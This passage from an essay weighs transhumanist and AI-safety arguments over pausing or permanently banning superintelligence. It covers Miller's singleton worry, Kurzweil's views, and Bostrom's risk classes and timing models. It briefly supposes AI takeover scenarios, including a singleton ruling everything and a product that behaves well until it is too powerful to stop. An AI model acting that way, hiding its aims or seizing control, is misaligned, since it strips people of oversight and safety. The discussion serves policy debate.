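The computer scientist Mark Miller, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, has a different objection to treaties. In a four-hour debate with Yudkowsky, who called for a treaty, Miller argued that a pause would increase the chance of a "singleton", a single superintelligence that rules everything, which he regards as the greatest danger. He would rather decentralize power and preserve human institutions as AI develops, according to the organizers' summary reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*.

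This reflects Miller's view that civilization is already a kind of superintelligence. The Foresight Institute's *Civilization as relevant superintelligence* argues for optimism on the grounds that people have experience aligning organizations with their goals, even if they don't yet know how to align AI.

A pause could lead to a singleton if one party cheated, because its secret project could get so far ahead that no other AI would be strong enough to check it. Chips and ideas would also pile up during the pause, so whoever moved first when it ended might advance very quickly. Kurzweil similarly predicted in 2005 that secretive government programs would create an unstable environment.

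How much this counts against a treaty depends on how quickly inspectors could catch a cheater and on what would happen without a treaty. If AI can speed up AI research, the leader in an open race might also pull away from its rivals. And a balance among several superintelligences might protect them from each other but not protect people. Miller and Yudkowsky discussed whether a coalition of AIs would leave humans out, an outcome that would be little better for humans than a singleton.

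Miller's argument is unusual in this dispute because it works better against a pause than against a permanent ban. The danger he describes comes from bans that end or fail. A permanent ban that everyone obeyed would prevent any superintelligence, including a singleton.

### What would protect people from strong AI

Kurzweil concedes that people "cannot rely on trial-and-error approaches" to existential risks and need the highest possible confidence in their strategies. He then endorses More's principle, apparently without noticing that More relied on learning by acting. Kurzweil is much closer to the precautionary side on particle accelerators. He thinks it very unlikely that one would set off a destructive chain reaction, but he still wants physicists to analyze the danger before they run new classes of experiment. He doesn't ask AI developers for a similar analysis before they build a smarter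 machine.

He also admits that the safeguards for nanotechnology would fail against strong AI, and that "inherently there will be no absolute protection" against it. The broadcast architecture works because nanobots lack the intelligence to get around it, but an intelligent machine could find a way. He cites Yudkowsky's warning that the first design of a self-improving AI must have "zero nonrecoverable errors", since nobody could recall it.

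Instead of protection, Kurzweil offers an open market, where customers must accept each small advance, and the spread of good values such as liberty and tolerance, which he hopes AI will absorb from the society that makes it. He also expects people to merge with machines, so that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us". He admits the weakness of this answer, writing, "If this sounds vague, it is."

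The computer scientist Bill Hibbard reviewed the book that October and thought it failed on this point. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) asked which of "us" AI would be. He answered that it would be the wealthy and powerful first, and everyone else only with their permission. He noted that nuclear weapons are also made by "us" and that nobody wants an open market in them. Customers can reject a product that harms them, but they have less reason to reject one that harms other people, and if a product behaves well until it is too powerful to stop, they can't reject it in time.

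Hibbard also disputed Kurzweil's claim that no purely technical strategy could work because a greater intelligence will always get around a lesser one. He argued that it won't if its designers make it not want to. That reply is sound in principle, and it gives developers both something to work on and a reason to wait until they have succeeded.

The merger has a timing problem. Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, but in *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024) he expects people to start adding nonbiological parts to their thinking only in the 2030s, and to think mostly with those parts by the end of that decade. By his own dates, machines will match people for some years before merging with them. If merging is what makes strong AI safe, developers should delay strong AI until the brain interfaces are ready.

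Merging with machines as Kurzweil proposes may be a long way off. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* points out that his "noninvasive" method, which would send billions of nanobots through the blood to install electrodes in the brain, depends on devices nobody has invented. The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that people would survive the process even if it worked. In a passage reprinted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), she warns that after too many changes the person who remains "may not even be you". If she is right, people would lose less from a ban on merging than Kurzweil thinks, since the upgrade would end some of the lives he hopes to extend.

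### Kurzweil since 2023

Although Kurzweil had accepted the idea of temporary moratoriums, he did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained that he found the criterion too vague and thought that those who paused might fall far behind those who didn't. He wanted a "more tailored" approach that would spare research in medicine, education and energy.

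The proposed pause would have been four months shorter than the gene-splicing pause Kurzweil had praised, but would have covered a much wider range of work. His complaint about vagueness is fair, because developers cannot be sure how powerful a model will be before they train it. Later proposals set limits on computing power instead. His worry about falling behind is a good objection to a voluntary pause but a weaker one to a treaty with inspections. His least convincing reason is the loss of benefits, since doctors and teachers could have kept using every existing model.

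A year later Kurzweil sounded less certain that only a dictatorship could restrain AI. He now called it "very difficult to usefully restrict development of any fundamental AI capability", and he welcomed the European Union's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries pledged to prioritize safe development. He now described market acceptance as "one hopeful argument". He also recognized that an arms race for superintelligence would make developers more likely to neglect safety, which is one of the main reasons people give for wanting a treaty.

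Kurzweil was hopeful because governments have refrained from nuclear war, which most people around him thought almost inevitable when he was growing up. This is an odd example for someone who had argued from inevitability, because it shows people avoiding an outcome that had seemed certain. It is also an imperfect guide to superintelligence, which, unlike a bomb, might act without waiting for a human decision.

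In November 2026 Fortune published a statement by Kurzweil, who now advises Subsense, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces. He described AI as a way for people to expand who they are, and added, "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans." If he is right, a permanent ban on enhancing the mind would stop people from doing something essential to them. But a ban on superintelligent machines would not have to forbid brain implants, and people who waited twenty years before expanding their minds further would still be human by his definition.

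## Superintelligence as humanity's destiny or moral duty

Some transhumanists would object to a permanent ban on superintelligence even if it deprived nobody of a cure. They believe that intelligence is bound to spread beyond biology and that people ought to help it do so. Others appeal to a duty, either to everything humanity could become or to the people who will otherwise die of aging. Writers often treat these claims as one, but they have different implications for a pause. Belief in destiny gives little reason to hurry. The duty to humanity's potential favors a pause that makes superintelligence safer, while the duty to people now alive limits how long the pause should last.

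### Intelligence spreading through the universe

In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. In the first four, patterns of information exist in atoms, then in DNA, brains and technology. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with its technology. In the sixth, this merged intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganizes matter and energy into the best computers that physics allows. Kurzweil calls this the "ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe".

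Kurzweil's evidence that intelligence will fill the universe is that major events in the history of life and technology have come faster and faster. He plots fifteen lists of such events, drawn up by different people, and finds the same overall acceleration. But everyone who drew up a list was looking back from the present, and people remember recent history in finer detail. Kurzweil's chart lists the personal computer and the World Wide Web as milestones fourteen years apart, and nobody could distinguish two events fourteen years apart in the age of the reptiles. Even if the acceleration is real, it doesn't show that intelligence will fill the universe.

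Max More treated expansion as something people choose. In the version that the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, the first of his 1992 Extropian Principles was "Boundless Expansion", which included an unlimited lifespan and expansion into the universe. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and Extropians as people who seek to increase it. By 2003 the first principle had become "Perpetual Progress". The text in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* includes political limits among those to remove, and a permanent ban on superintelligence would be such a limit. However, More also called for greater wisdom, as he had in 1992, and for growth "in healthy directions". Another of the 2003 principles, listed in Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, is self-direction,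 which is hard to reconcile with a few people building a superintelligence on everyone else's behalf.

In *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), published in Mindplex, the writer Giulio Prisco answers the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence mostly with practical arguments, such as that a Western ban would leave the technology to China. But he also believes that giving birth to "our superintelligent mind children" is humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty", and that people who think so must oppose any ban. His advice is "full speed ahead, and the universe will provide", and he hopes that flesh-and-blood humans will stay relevant.

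Prisco also says that trying to stop the change is futile, which creates the same difficulty as Kurzweil's claim of inevitability. If a ban could succeed, superintelligence is not destined, and Prisco needs another reason to think it should exist.

The direction of evolution is not a reason for machines to replace people. Evolution produced parasites as well as brains, and transhumanists in particular shouldn't take its results as instructions, since they want to abolish aging, which also evolved. The values of a more intelligent being don't automatically have authority over people either. In IEET's *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, Bostrom agrees with the philosopher Nicholas Agar that humans have no general reason to value something just because some possible posthumans would. Bostrom claims instead that some things may already be valuable for humans even though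 humans would have to become posthuman to realize them. That would give people a reason to change themselves, but it doesn't justify replacing them with machines.

Even people who believe intelligence is destined to fill the universe have no reason to rush. The universe is nearly fourteen billion years old, and a fifty-year pause would not noticeably change when that happens.

### Why Bostrom counted arrested development as a catastrophe

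Bostrom, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce, had a more careful argument against permanent renunciation. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he included among such risks any outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, even if nobody died early. He sorted the risks into four classes:

- **Bangs** are sudden extinctions. A badly programmed superintelligence could cause one.
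- **Crunches** are futures in which human life continues but humanity never develops into posthumanity.
- **Shrieks** are futures in which posthumanity arrives but realizes only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers** are futures in which a posthuman civilization gradually loses the things people value.

A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence might lead to what Nick Bostrom calls a "crunch", in which humanity survives but can never become posthuman. His closest example is a religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to stop progress permanently.

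This conclusion depends heavily on his definition. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the definition puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt many people would agree, and note that transhumanists are an unusual group. Of the 760 members who answered a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent were men. An unpopular view can still be right, and two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. But a person who sees no special value in posthuman life has little reason to call its absence a catastrophe.

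Bostrom thought a crunch was much less likely than a bang and advised readers not to let the possibility dominate their thinking unless technological and economic development slowed substantially.

In 2003 he estimated that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even if everyone remains biological. For a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, safety still matters more than speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

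The reasoning that counts most strongly against permanent renunciation also supports a pause, provided the pause reduces the total risk. By Bostrom's count, a fifty-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by five millionths of a percentage point. But a pause could also raise the risk, for instance by becoming permanent or by leaving people exposed for longer to dangers that a safe superintelligence could have removed.

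### The 97 percent calculation

The answer changes if only people now alive count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes that view and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. He estimates that without it the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that with it medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a developed country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

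If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after choosing to launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever *x* is below about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

The threshold is so high mainly because the model assumes superintelligence would let people live another 1,400 years. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent. The model also treats a 3 percent chance of living another 1,400 years as better than 40 years for certain, and few people would take that bet. Above all, the model doesn't include the option of waiting, so it can be used against a permanent ban but not against a pause.

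Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. In it, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The table shows some of the waiting times that maximize life expectancy in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
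| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years, which brings the risk down to about 19 percent. Waiting longer would lose more lives to ordinary causes than it saved. The best wait rises to about eleven years if people discount future years of life at 3 percent a year.

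These waits are probably too short. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives the right average lifespan but overstates deaths in the first years. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. With that rate in his formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because death rates will rise as the people now alive get older, but a pause of several years would still be easier to justify than the table suggests.

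### When to pause

Bostrom's more detailed models concern when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers can directly study a system that is ready to become artificial general intelligence. He therefore favors reaching that point quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His advice assumes that developers can study such a system without losing control of it.

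Bostrom also worries that a pause might never end. People might keep postponing the launch, and those in charge will seldom be very old or very sick. He thinks this danger is greatest under a tightly enforced international ban. It is smaller if the leading developer pauses on its own, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he says the leading developers are now only a few months ahead, so such a pause would be short. A longer one would require the kind of agreement he fears might become permanent.

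Bostrom denies that his models alone justify any particular policy. They leave out the interests of future generations, which led him to the opposite emphasis in 2003. If those interests count even a little, a launch with a high risk of extinction becomes very hard to defend.

### Replies on behalf of the living

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that superintelligence must be built now or never, and Bostrom's later models don't depend on that assumption. The remaining dispute is over how likely catastrophe is and who may accept that risk. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the gamble to jumping off a cliff because living at high altitude is uncomfortable. They also point out that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, and that nobody has asked the families either.

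Bostrom's main calculation averages over everyone, which hides this problem. He acknowledges, though, that old, sick or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure. A 90-year-old has little to lose from an early launch, while a ten-year-old could wait thirty years for better odds and still expect to be alive.

Wood (2026) wants people to lose less by waiting for superintelligence. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, he argues that people tolerate more risk from AI when they see no other hope of defeating aging. He is the part-time executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which gives middle-aged mice several repair treatments at once and hopes to at least double their remaining lifespan. Its first project used four treatments and fell short of that goal, and its second will use eight.

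Bostrom's models support Wood's reasoning, and the treatments wouldn't need to exist yet. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence. Most people now alive could then expect to see it. However, Wood is asking for donations, and treatments that work in mice often fail in people. His plan would also do less about the other motives for haste he lists, which are profit, geopolitics and personal prestige.

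### The Transhumanist Declarations

Neither version of the *Transhumanist Declaration*, the movement's best-known statement, includes a duty to build superintelligence, though the original gives reasons to oppose an unnecessary ban. Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998), a group of 22 that included More, Vita-More and Bostrom, wrote that version. They foresaw overcoming the limits of both human and artificial intellects, and thought people would do better to embrace new technology than to ban it. They said it would be tragic if needless prohibitions kept the benefits from arriving, and also if advanced technology led to the extinction of intelligent life.

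The board of Humanity+ adopted a revised Transhumanist Declaration in March 2009. Its opening points are more cautious. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Transhumanist Declaration on Human Potential*, which reproduces them, describes humanity's potential as "still mostly unrealized", but also warns that people could lose most or all of what they value and that "not all change is progress". A later point makes reducing existential risk an urgent priority. According to the outline in the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Transhumanist Declaration*, the declaration also extends moral concern to AI. But concern for the welfare of any artificial minds that may exist is different from a duty to create them, so the duty Prisco describes goes well beyond what Humanity+ adopted.

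### Dissent and the route through enhancement

Yudkowsky's views were once closer to Prisco's. He wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* in 2000, and says he spent several years hoping to create AI as quickly as possible. He still wants superintelligence eventually, but he changed his mind about rushing it when he recognized that alignment, the work of giving an AI goals that are safe for people, "didn't come free".

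The sociologist James Hughes, a former executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, still defends human enhancement but opposes alien machine minds. The title of his October 2026 essay, *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, refers to Agar's argument that radically enhanced posthumans and ordinary humans probably could not live together.

His position raises the possibility that people could permanently give up superintelligent AI without losing humanity's potential. They might become far more intelligent through genetic engineering, brain implants or uploading (transferring a mind to a computer that emulates the brain). These methods might take a century or more to develop, but that delay hardly matters if the future lasts a billion years. A permanent ban on superintelligent AI would then not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, as long as it allowed these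 other methods.

Existing proposals to ban superintelligence might also rule out routes such as mind uploading. An uploaded mind would presumably match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so it could fall under the definition of superintelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill. Any ban would also have to last while people got better at evading it.

Enhancement also has dangers. In 2002 Bostrom described an upload that repeatedly improves itself, leaves everyone else behind and stops others from uploading, a scenario he classed as a "shriek". An upload would at least start with human values, which no one can guarantee for a machine designed from scratch, but those values could include the desire to rule the world that some humans have. The slower routes would do little for people who are already old, unless doctors could preserve their brains and revive them later.

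### Torres's critique

The philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of transhumanism, doubts that uploading would save anybody. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) argues that an upload would be somebody else, because a computer could run two copies of an uploaded mind and one person cannot be in two places at once. The argument is strong when there are two copies, but it is less clear that a single copy would not be the original person. If Torres is right, uploading could still preserve humanity's long-run potential, but it would not save people now alive from dying.

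Torres also describes plans to replace biological humans with uploads or independent AIs as "digital eugenics". Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, cites Elon Musk's remark that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, and many readers took Musk to mean that humanity's role is to start something greater and then give way to it. Torres sees a similar aim in the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". But Alexander wants to give scientists the time they need to solve alignment, so he objects to permanent renunciation, not to delay.

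Transhumanists can fairly answer that most of them don't want humanity to die out. The 2009 declaration emphasizes individual choice, and in Bostrom's 2026 models, universal death is the disaster people are trying to avoid. Even Peter Thiel, the investor Torres uses as an example, said he would rather keep his body than become a computer program.

Torres's objection about consent is harder to answer. Torres claims, without citing a survey, that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want a superintelligence to take over. It seems likely that most don't, and nobody could opt out of living with one. Prisco's request that his side's voices count as well is reasonable, but his side would probably lose a vote on the question.
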